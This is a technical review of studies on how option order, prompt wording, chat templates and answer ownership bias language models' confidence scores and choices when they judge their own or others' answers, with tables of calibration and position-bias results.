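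A model's preference for a particular answer word can depend on its training. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* reports that further training LLaVA-1.5 on questions about attributes, counting and parts made it answer "true" too often on statements about spatial relations. This lowered its accuracy by about 3 points, even though none of the new training questions were true/false.

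### Wording, language and template

Researchers have tested other features of the prompt more often than the order of the verdicts. The largest effect of wording comes from GPT-3.5, an old model. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) had it judge proposed answers to 300 mathematical word problems. Replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 49.0% with one prompt and from 77.0% to 62.0% with another. When the instructions also told the model to solve the problem first, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points with the first prompt and raised it by 5.3 points with the second. As with option order in the first pass, presentation seems to matter most when the model has little other basis for its judgment.

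A milder change in presentation had less effect. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. Each model picked an answer and then judged it with one of two prompts, which differed only in an opening sentence that presented the task as an audit. Changing the sentence moved AUROC by 0.03 or less in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and by 0.07 in the tenth. ECE moved by up to 0.06.

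The model and benchmark mattered far more. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for a confidence score based on the average probability of the tokens in the chosen option. On TruthfulQA, the same model's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.67. TinyLlama's was 0.36, so it usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones.

P(True) ranked answers better but was not better calibrated. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose from 0.17 with the token-based score to 0.24 with P(True). A second pass may also not be worth the extra computation. On TruthfulQA, a simpler score based on the total probability of the option's text had an AUROC of 0.74 for this model, although it sometimes selected different answers.

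*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* changed the language of the judging instruction but kept the question and answer fixed. It tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration was poor throughout, with average ECEs of 0.27 to 0.37 on three benchmarks, while average AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Changing the instruction language shifted average ECE by at most 0.04 and average AUROC by at most 0.02. Some individual scores changed far more. One correct French answer got a P(True) of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

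Even formatting that users never see can change the score. A chat template is formatting of this kind that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and Qwen3-8B's template can also switch the model's thinking mode on or off. The same study measured P(True) for 34,560 of the model's answers in both modes, without letting it write any reasoning.

| Measure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
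| Median P(True) | 1.000 | 0.516 |
| ECE | 0.236 | 0.143 |
| Brier score | 0.238 | 0.270 |
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.572 |

The answers were identical, and 50.2% of them were correct. With thinking on, the scores moved towards the middle, close to the overall accuracy. ECE therefore improved, even though the scores had almost stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. They probably stopped because the model normally begins with reasoning in this mode, so the probability of "True" as its next word means little.

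### The same answer in a different turn

The models in the 2022 experiments read plain text, without the labels that chat templates use to show who wrote what. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model assigns more confidence to an answer when it appears in the model's own turn of the conversation, an effect they call ownership bias.

The experiment included a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one condition, the user asks an MMLU question, the model's turn contains an answer, and the user asks how likely that answer is to be correct. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the answer, and the model's turn contains only its judgement.

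They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage from 0 to 100, and as a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

Average confidence was higher in the model's own turn for every method and every model. The mean rise was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The rise varied widely. Percentages rose by only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B, which had the smallest rise in P(True).

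The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, with rises of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. On other tasks, mean P(True) rose by 0.195 on GSM8K, by 0.094 on TruthfulQA and by 0.075 on MMLU questions without their options. The two largest Qwen and Gemma models showed a much smaller effect on GSM8K, with rises in P(True) of 0.085 and 0.022.

The direction is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which should make them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly assume consistency, as if an answer would appear in their own turn only if they had been confident in it.

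### What "own" means here

In the main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options into the model's turn, one at a time, instead of having the model generate an answer. At most one of the options could be the answer the model would have picked, so an "own" answer here is one that appeared in the model's turn.

Ownership bias depends on where an answer appears, so it differs from the problem that Kadavath and colleagues described. They expected a model to have trouble judging samples it had generated because it would find their mistakes plausible. Both problems could occur when a model generates an answer and then judges it in the same conversation.

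The GSM8K result comes closest to testing this combination, because those problems have no answer options to insert and the paper describes the answers as self-generated. P(True) rose by an average of 0.195, more than on MMLU, but the tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that real authorship adds to the effect.

The two conditions differ in wording as well as speaker. The prompts for percentages and phrases ask about "your answer" when the answer is in the model's turn and "the answer" when it is in the user's. The opening instruction also differs. Some of the rise could come from the word "your", and separating the effect of wording from that of the speaker would require keeping the wording fixed while moving the answer.

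Other studies show that telling a model who wrote a text can be enough to change its judgement. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rate texts under true and false author labels. Falsely labelling a text as the judge's own raised its rating for informativeness by 8 to 10 percentage points. Reputation also mattered. Claude's texts received 60% of the preference votes under their true label but 18% when labelled as Gemini's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a weaker and less consistent effect than in its main experiments when it tested question answering with answers the models had not written.

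### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple fix that requires no retraining. After the model answers as usual, the system copies the answer into a new user message and then asks for a confidence score.

The table shows its effect on P(True). The first column of numbers gives the rise in mean confidence when the answer moves into the model's turn. The other columns give ECE for the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and for the chat model with the answer in each turn.

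| Model | Rise in P(True) | ECE, base model | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.192 |
| Average | 0.158 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

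On average, the fix closes about half of the gap between the chat models and their base versions. Most of the rest comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which raised the average ECE to 0.272 even without a chat template. The other two methods improved more but started with higher ECE, which fell on average from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases.

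The same paper also measured the chat models' calibration in the first pass, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The average ECE was 0.220. P(True) was therefore worse calibrated than the first answer when the candidate appeared in the model's turn, and slightly better calibrated when it appeared in the user's.

Lowering the model's confidence will usually reduce ECE on this test, even if the model gets no better at judging each answer, because its scores are too high overall. Only one inserted answer in four was correct, so the four scores for a question should add up to about 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's.

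A system in normal use would ask only about the answer the model chose. On these MMLU questions, the chat models' first choices were right between 58% and 83% of the time. If a model is right 75% of the time and its average confidence in its choices is 0.90, lowering that confidence by 0.16 nearly removes its overconfidence of 0.15. If its average confidence is 0.80, the same change turns overconfidence of 0.05 into underconfidence of 0.11. Qwen3 4B may show a similar effect, since its mean P(True) fell by 0.164 while its ECE hardly changed.

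Giving every option a confidence of 0.25 would produce an ECE of zero on this test and a Brier score of 0.1875. The average Brier score for P(True) was 0.297 with the answer in the model's turn and 0.208 with it in the user's, so even the better placement was slightly worse than the constant score. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B did clearly better than the constant, with 0.116 and 0.150. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether moving the answer helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones, which abstention requires.

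### When the options stay in view

A model can judge one answer at a time while still seeing the others. In the MMLU experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept all four options in the judging prompt and gave the proposed answer as a letter. The order of the options could therefore still affect the score, as could a preference for certain letters. They had the model judge every letter equally often, which balances these effects in the averages, but did not report confidence for each letter separately.

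*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measures how the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affects a reasoning model's stated confidence. It asks the model the same question with the options in several orders, and takes five answers with stated confidences in each order. Average confidence would differ between orders by chance, so the study estimates this random variation from the spread within each order. It then subtracts that estimate from the variation between orders and attributes the rest to order.

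Confidence can be stable but inaccurate. On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its accuracy was 4% to 7%, but its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 by every measure.

When a model compares its earlier answer with someone else's, both position and ownership may affect its choice. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) showed a model two medical answers, one labelled as the AI's and one as a physician's, and then swapped their positions. In 92 cases where the model's earlier answer was wrong, the model chose it again 70.7% of the time when it was at A and 68.5% when it was at B. Position made little difference, so it can't explain why the model kept its mistakes. The AI label might, but the model had picked those answers before anyone labelled them and may still have found them more convincing.

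## Does order matter when a model chooses among its own answers?

When a model chooses among its own answers, the order in which they are listed can change which one it picks. But in the most direct early test, which Ren and colleagues ran on PaLM 2 in 2023, order hardly changed how often the model picked correctly. They reported only overall scores, so their result doesn't show how many individual choices changed. PaLM 2 is now obsolete, and no newer study appears to have repeated the test on a current model.

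### Turning written answers into options

The probability that a model gives to a whole written answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, partly because every extra token lowers that probability. Ren and colleagues therefore converted open questions into questions that a model could answer with one letter. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration in this format.

They scored each question's four sampled answers, minus any duplicates, in three main ways.

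"Sample and Select" has the model judge its answers together. The prompt labels each answer with a letter and asks the model to choose one. Each answer's score comes from the probability the model assigns to its letter.

"Sample and Eval" is a pointwise judgement, much like P(True). The prompt contains one answer, a question about whether it is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and the options "A) Yes" and "B) No". The score is the probability of "Yes".

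The hybrid method picks an answer with Sample and Select, discards the score from that step, and scores the picked answer with Sample and Eval. This lets the model compare the answers side by side without making the final score depend on the other answers in the list.

The joint score is hard to compare across questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model is asked to name a planet with rings and gives Saturn, Uranus, Mars and Venus, of which the first two are right. It is also asked when Ronald Reagan was assassinated, a question from one of Ren and colleagues' prompts, and gives four different dates. All four are wrong, because Reagan survived the shooting.

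| | Planet with rings | Reagan's assassination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer picked | Saturn (right) | March 30, 1981 (wrong) |
| Probability of its letter among the four | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Probability of "Yes" when judged alone | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "None of the above" as a fifth option | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Hybrid score, minus "None of the above" | 0.90 | −0.30 |

Saturn gets only 0.50 because Uranus, which is also correct, takes most of the rest. Ren and colleagues call this probability dispersion. The assassination date gets 0.85 because the model has to choose something and the other dates seem even less likely. A system that withheld answers scoring below 0.6 would withhold Saturn and report the date. The third problem is position bias, which means that an answer's score depends on its place in the list. If Uranus came first, the model might give Uranus 0.50 and Saturn 0.40.

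Ren and colleagues recommended using the raw score behind each letter, before the model's scores are scaled to add up to one, to counter dispersion. They added "None of the above" for lists with no right answer, and treated a high probability for it as a sign that the picked answer was wrong. They averaged the scores over different orders of the answers to counter position bias.

Newer evidence confirms that a model can become less confident in a right answer when the question has other right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on those with six, but its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. P(True), which judges one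 answer at a time, fell only from 79.2% to 75.4%, although its scores were far too high throughout.

### Which scores worked best?

Ren and colleagues ran their main test on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They graded the answers with a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, whose grades match people's 90% to 95% of the time. The table gives PaLM 2's results, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than chance.

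| Scoring method | Accuracy of picked answers (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 48.23 | 39.80 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 52.75 | 50.09 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26 | 53.17 |
| Sample and Select with "None of the above" | 58.13 | 72.59 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 | 73.79 |
| Sample and Eval, other answers shown | 59.00 | 68.78 |
| Hybrid | 58.26 | 73.76 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.14 | 75.34 |

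Sample and Select chose better answers than either score based on the answer's own probability, but its scores barely ranked right picks above wrong ones. Adding a "None of the above" option raised its AUROC by 19 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. The forced choice therefore seems to have caused much of the poor ranking, and the raw letter scores were not comparable across questions.

Showing a model the other answers while it judged each answer separately lowered AUROC by 5 points. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found that showing their models five samples improved their judgements.

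Whether comparing answers side by side helped also depended on the model. PaLM 2 picked slightly better answers when it judged them separately. GPT-3 was right 72.24% of the time when it compared them (Sample and Select) and 67.83% when it judged them separately (Sample and Eval), although none of its scores had an AUROC above 52. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* that joint scoring was more accurate than pointwise scoring on mathematics and puzzles.

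### Averaging over every order

To test for position bias, Ren and colleagues compared Sample and Select's results with the answers in their original order to its average results over every possible order. Four different answers can be ordered in 24 ways. They ran the test on TruthfulQA and on 1,000 examples from TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts for the model to summarise.

| | Original order | Average over all orders |
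|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | 58.26 | 58.87 |
| TruthfulQA AUROC | 53.17 | 52.13 |
| TL;DR accuracy (%) | 70.20 | 70.70 |
| TL;DR AUROC | 46.65 | 43.94 |

Averaging over different answer orders raised accuracy by five answers out of 817 on TruthfulQA and by five summaries out of 1,000 on TL;DR. The automatic marking is wrong far more often than that. Ren and colleagues judged the difference "not that significant" and kept the original order in their other experiments, because averaging needs up to 24 prompts per question.

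AUROC fell on both tasks, which is odd because averaging should remove noise. The drops may be due to chance, since with this many questions the AUROC of an uninformative score varies by about 2 points between samples, though the difference between two methods varies less when both score the same questions. Averaging also did not address dispersion or forced choices, which hurt the ranking more than the noise did.

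The ablation used a score with an AUROC of 53, which is close to chance, so an order effect could hardly make it much worse. A stronger test would have used the version with "None of the above", which had an AUROC of 72.59. Its score depends on the probability of the last option, which could change when the answers above it are reordered.

### How choices can change while accuracy stays the same

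Suppose a model compares one right and one wrong answer on each of 100 questions. On 60 of them it picks the right answer in either order, and on the other 40 it picks whichever answer comes first. If the right answer comes first in half of those 40, the model scores 80. If every pair is then reversed, the model gets those 20 questions wrong and the other 20 right, so it still scores 80 even though 40 of its 100 choices have changed.

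Ren and colleagues sampled answers independently, so right answers probably fell at each letter about equally often. Gains and losses in accuracy from position bias would then largely cancel. Moving every right answer to the same letter, as Zheng and colleagues did with exam questions, would have prevented this cancellation.

Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches between two right answers or two wrong ones. In the ringed-planet example, reordering the answers could change the model's choice from Saturn to Uranus without affecting accuracy.

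In practice, order affects which database query a model chooses. Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Training with Memory*, gave a model eight candidate queries written by a different model. When the queries were shown in two different orders, the model picked the same one only 19% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. But the eight queries produced only about two different results on average, so many of the changes in choice would have made no difference to the user.

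A second 2023 test on PaLM 2, in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, also reported only totals. The model saw several of its own responses and selected the one most consistent with the others. Overall results were similar across five random orders, so the paper concluded that order had minimal effect. But the results could also have been similar if many individual choices had changed and the changes had cancelled out.

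Order can also change a model's confidence without changing its choice. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed models an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw, in both orders. On items where a model chose correctly both times, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned for longer when the original came second. The effect was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini reported high confidence on every item, so an effect could appear only in the length of its reasoning.

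These models were judging work they had not produced, so the effect may be larger or smaller for their own answers. But Ren and colleagues' accuracy figures could not have shown a change of this kind, and their AUROC would show it only if the change altered the ranking.

### Picking out its own answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, looked at position more closely, but with a different task. They asked models to pick out their own answer from a list of two, three or five answers. A choice counted as correct if the model had written that answer, even if the answer was false.

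The ten models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Llama 3, all since superseded. Each wrote questions intended to help it recognise its own answers later. One question was to invent an entity and describe three of its powers. All ten models then answered the questions without any hint of the questions' purpose. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, and longer lists appeared in 30 random arrangements per question.

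The models did not reliably recognise their own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Weaker models generally chose the answers of stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they asked which answer the models preferred, and so concluded that models tend to pick the answer that seems best, whichever model wrote it.

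In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, and also found little self-recognition. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. The models saw one text at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models still favour certain positions in a list of answers.

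In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, models differed in which position they favoured. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first answer, and Claude 3 Opus favoured the last. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no preference between two answers but strongly favoured the last of three or five. The answers were always lettered in alphabetical order, so any of these preferences could be for a letter rather than a position.

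Longer answers strengthened whatever preference a model had. Accuracy also changed with length, but differently across models. Gemini usually picked another model's answer, but did better than chance when the two answers totaled 300 to 450 words. A correction estimated from pairs of short answers may therefore be wrong for longer answers or longer lists.

### When does order decide the choice?

Davidson and colleagues describe the choice with a simple statistical model. Each answer has a hidden score, which is its appeal to the judge plus random noise. An answer in the favoured position also has a bonus, β, added to its score. The judge picks the answer with the highest score.

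For two answers, A and B, with average appeal μ_A and μ_B, the chance of picking A when it has the favoured place is:

P(A picked) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B + β) ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2.

Suppose B is the better answer by one unit. The table shows how often the judge picks it for different values of β.

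| Place bonus β | B in the favoured place | B in the other place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 64% | 75% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 24% | 61% |
| 4 | 100% | 2% | 51% |

With a small position bonus, the model usually chooses the better answer in either order. When the bonus is 4, position determines almost every choice and average accuracy falls to chance. Asking in both orders and counting the votes would then produce a tie on nearly every question.

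The model also helps explain how Ren and colleagues could have found such small gains. With a bonus of 0.5, moving the better answer changes its chance of being picked by 22 percentage points, but removing the preference completely would raise average accuracy by only 1.3 points. Their gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are compatible with a substantial preference for one position, but do not establish one, because the real lists had up to four answers and the differences in appeal are unknown.

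Davidson and colleagues also noticed that models were more accurate when choosing against their usual preference. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer but was more often right when it picked the first. The table shows the same pattern. With a bonus of 1 and both orders equally common, picks from the favoured place are right 65% of the time (92 / (92 + 50)), compared with 86% for picks from the other place (50 / (50 + 8)), because an answer without the bonus has to be clearly better to win.

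The evidence partly supports the model, which predicts how accuracy should fall as the list gets longer. For many of the ten language models, the results with two, three and five answers agreed fairly well, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better on long lists than their two-answer results implied, and GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse. The researchers also collected pairs in which a judge consistently favoured one answer over the other. When they added a third answer, the preference held in 985 cases and reversed in 18. These pairs had a clear winner, so they are weak evidence about close comparisons, where order matters most.

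A fixed bonus for one place is probably too simple, because Davidson and colleagues' results show that it would have to change with the length and number of answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports another complication from questions with 20 options. Researchers shuffled only the options that the model had almost ruled out, while the plausible options kept their places and letters. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. A bonus for a plausible option's place can't explain those changes, because no plausible option moved. Both models changed more answers when they were less certain, as in the first-answer experiments.

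### Does it matter that the answer is the model's own?

None of these tests shows whether order matters more or less when a model judges its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared the two cases using data from an earlier experiment. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, had each chosen between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. In some pairs, the judge had written the model's description. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that chose the first text both times, or the second both times, was following position.

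In the 27 sets of trials with the necessary records, position determined between 8% and 84% of choices, with a median of 40%. In the four groups of trials where Żatuchin could make the comparison, position determined an average of 42% of choices when the judge had written one of the texts and 41% when it hadn't. Żatuchin concluded that the bias did not depend on who wrote the text.

Results varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1 70B followed position on 72% of its own product descriptions and 26% of other models', while Mixtral's results went in the opposite direction. Some of this variation may come from unstable measurements. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of the film test and 49% of the time in another run of the same test that day. Four groups are too few to show that it makes no difference whether the model wrote the text. The task also differs from choosing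 the right answer among one's own, because it measured preference and always included a human's text.

### What newer methods do about order

Recent systems often shuffle the answers as a precaution. Buvanesh and colleagues put a model's samples into new random groups for each round of scoring, which spreads any order effect across the samples but doesn't measure it. *Selecting or Solving?* measures which letters a judge picks, but cannot separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its label.

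The closest successor to Sample and Select keeps a fixed order. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's most likely answer and eight random samples, and uses a second, smaller model to group answers that agree in meaning. Each group becomes one lettered option, and "None of the above" comes last. The confidence in the original answer is the probability of its group's letter.

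Grouping addresses dispersion by merging different wordings of the same answer, so they no longer compete. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC from 0.741 to 0.850. P(True), which judges the answer alone, scored 0.785, so the lettered list did better than P(True) only after duplicates were merged. The full method also had a better (lower) Brier score than P(True) for all seven models, on both Natural Questions and a trivia benchmark. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.160 with the full method and 0.192 with P(True).

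The grouping starts with the answer under assessment, so that answer's group always forms first. In Cao and colleagues' example, it gets the letter A. If the prompts list the groups in that order, a model that favours A will be more confident in every answer it assesses. The good Brier scores make a very large increase in confidence unlikely, but the main experiments do not vary the order, so they cannot rule out a smaller one.

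## Is it the same bias as in the first answer?

Testing whether answering and judging share a bias requires measuring which options a model favours in each pass, on the same questions. *Selecting or Solving?*, a November 2026 study from Meta, comes closest to doing this. It compared the letters in a pool of sampled answers with the letters that several judges then picked. Its results bear on all three meanings of "inherit": that judging has the same kind of weakness as answering, that a model has the same preference in both passes, and that a model endorses in the second pass choices it made in the first because of the options' order.

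### How the study compared the two passes

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that takes images and text as input, answered each multiple-choice question about a video eight times. It received 64 frames from the video (32 on one benchmark) and reasoned step by step before giving a letter. A judge, which the paper calls a verifier, then received its own sample of frames, the question, the options and the eight candidate answers, and picked one letter. The researchers also had each judge answer the questions without the candidates, which gives the judge's own first answers.

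The judges ranged from Phi-3.5-Vision, which got 32.5% of questions right by itself on the main benchmark, Video-Holmes, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 54.1%. Most judged another model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also judged their own, but the study reports letter preferences for self-judging only for Qwen3.5-27B.

Two measures describe the judges' preferences. A-lift is how often a judge picks A minus how often A is correct. If A is correct on 20 of 100 questions and the judge picks it on 28, its A-lift is +8 points. Primacy is the average position of the correct option minus the average position of the judge's pick, scaled for the length of the list. It is positive when the judge's picks come earlier, on average, than the correct options. A judge can have an A-lift of zero and still tend to pick earlier options, as Phi-3.5 did on the benchmark TempCompass.

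Both measures compare totals, so they can miss changes that cancel out. The study never reordered the options, so it measured uneven choices without directly measuring order effects.

The options' letters were also always in alphabetical order, so the results can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for its place in the list. Other work suggests that place matters by itself when the list is long. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from as many as 160 candidates favoured early ones, and they showed a similar preference when the researchers reversed the numbering. But in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 experiments, letters mattered more than place for GPT-3.5-turbo on four-option questions, so neither explanation is safe to assume for the video results.

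### Does judging have the same kind of weakness?

Phi-3.5 clearly favoured early slots. The table shows how often it picked each letter on Video-Holmes, minus how often that letter was correct, in percentage points.

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.25 | +3.81 | +2.34 | +1.52 | −4.41 | −7.51 |

The candidate answers from Qwen3.5-27B can't explain this pattern. They leaned towards B and C, and A appeared among them about 1.4 points less often than it was correct. The excess of A's therefore arose when Phi-3.5 made its choice.

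The preference also reduced accuracy. On EgoSchema, a set of 500 five-option questions, E was the most common correct answer, at 23.4%. Phi-3.5 picked E only 13.4% of the time when given 48 frames, and its A-lift was +8.0.

The stronger judges showed no such lean towards A. This table gives A-lift for four judges.

| Judge | Video-Holmes | MLVU-Test | EgoSchema | VRBench | TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
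| Phi-3.5 | +4.2 | +8.6 | +8.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, judging itself | −2.8 | −2.2 | +0.6 | not run | −0.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.6 | −3.4 | +0.6 | not run | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | −1.9 | −2.8 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

The researchers tested 22 combinations of judge and benchmark, and five showed a significant A-lift after correction for the number of tests. Four were positive, all from Phi-3.5, and one was negative (−2.8, from Qwen3.5-27B). Weaker judges had higher A-lifts overall, but within benchmarks the trend was no longer significant once Phi-3.5 was left out. The researchers conclude that the bias appears below a threshold of ability, but only Phi-3.5 was clearly below that threshold, so the result could also be peculiar to that model.

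A larger comparison of text judges supports the link between position bias and ability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far slot A's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models were generally less biased than small or cheap ones.

Capable judges can still depend heavily on order when the candidates are hard to tell apart. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) made four judges choose between two summaries, showing each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, chose the same slot both times for 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%, so order decided more than half of its verdicts.

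Some models are biased almost entirely towards one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) also compared judgements of summaries in both orders. It counted 908 cases as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model favoured the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 biased cases, and it favoured the second text in 68 and the first in 38.

The video questions had correct answers that a strong judge could often find, but two decent summaries may differ very little. This difference is consistent with the first-pass experiments, where order mattered most when a model had little other basis for choosing.

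These judges mostly assessed work they had not produced. But in Żatuchin's reanalysis, position decided a median of 40% of items, and that share was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the texts. In one extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product description in 92% of trials.

Position bias can also distort a comparison between a judge's own text and other text. When position decides a pair, each text wins in one of the two orders, which pulls its win rate towards 50%. In Żatuchin's data, Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions over human ones 19.5 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions over human ones. On the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, the difference was 1.9 points in favour of its own. Mixtral's apparent 12.1-point preference for its own descriptions likewise shrank to 0.2 points.

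So judging does inherit the bias in the first sense: it can show the same kind of order effect as answering, and nothing so far suggests that a model avoids it by judging its own work. Jeong and colleagues' database test, where a model rarely picked the same query after reordering, supports this more directly than the video study does, because it changed the order. The size of the effect varies too much between models and tasks to give a single figure.

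### The link with bare-letter replies

Phi-3.5's preference for A depended on the form of its reply. The prompt asked for a reply such as "Answer: B", but Phi-3.5 often gave only the letter. With 48 frames, bare letters made up 45% of its replies on MLVU-Test, 33% on Video-Holmes and 54% on EgoSchema. A-lift in these replies was +29.1, +24.0 and +13.8 points. Replies in the requested form showed no significant preference for A on any of the three benchmarks.

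Harder questions might have produced both the bare letters and the preference for A. To check, the researchers looked at questions where Phi-3.5 changed its reply form when given a different number of frames. On these questions, bare-letter replies favoured A by 25 points more than replies in the requested form on MLVU-Test, and by 18 points more on Video-Holmes. The effect of the number of frames alone was far too small to explain the difference.

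InternVL3-38B also received the MLVU-Test questions on which Phi-3.5 had replied with a bare letter. Its A-lift was +1.0 on one set and zero on the other, compared with +27.9 and +29.1 for Phi-3.5. The questions themselves therefore did not bias every judge towards A.

"Answer: B" takes five tokens and a bare letter takes three, so neither reply contains any reasoning, and Li and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompts reduced order gaps in most models doesn't clearly apply here. The researchers also didn't require either form. A bare letter may be a sign that Phi-3.5 was falling back on a default, in which case forcing it to write "Answer:" would not help.

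A scoring program that accepted only replies in the requested form would discard between 22% and 63% of Phi-3.5's replies, depending on the benchmark and the number of frames. Because the discarded replies contain the bias, Phi-3.5 would then look almost unbiased.

### Does a model keep the same preference in both passes?

The clearest contrast in the video study is between Qwen3.5-27B's lean towards B and C and Phi-3.5's lean towards the start of the list. This rules out the simplest kind of inheritance, in which a judge's slot preference mirrors the pool's. But two different models may have different preferences anyway, so the contrast doesn't show whether either model carries its own preference from one pass to the next. Testing that requires using the same model for both passes.

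When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own answers on Video-Holmes, it picked A 2.8 points less often than A was correct. It had also picked A too rarely in its first answers, by about 1.4 points. The same bias against A could explain both results.

A simpler explanation is that the judge mostly repeated the answers in front of it. That would account for about half of the 2.8 points, and the remaining 1.4 or so would have arisen during judging. The study doesn't report how often Qwen3.5-27B picked each letter, so it is unclear whether the model also favoured B and C as a judge.

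The measurement was sensitive to the limit on reply length. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some of Qwen3.5-27B's responses. The model's A-lift was then about +2.2 on Video-Holmes and +5.8 on MLVU-Test. When they raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and improved the program that extracted the answers, the figures became −2.8 and −2.2. The higher limit alone was enough to reverse both signs. The TempCompass and EgoSchema figures for this model still come from the lower limit, so they are weak evidence.

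A different experiment with the same model provides better evidence against a fixed preference. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had models grade a text by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A model with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

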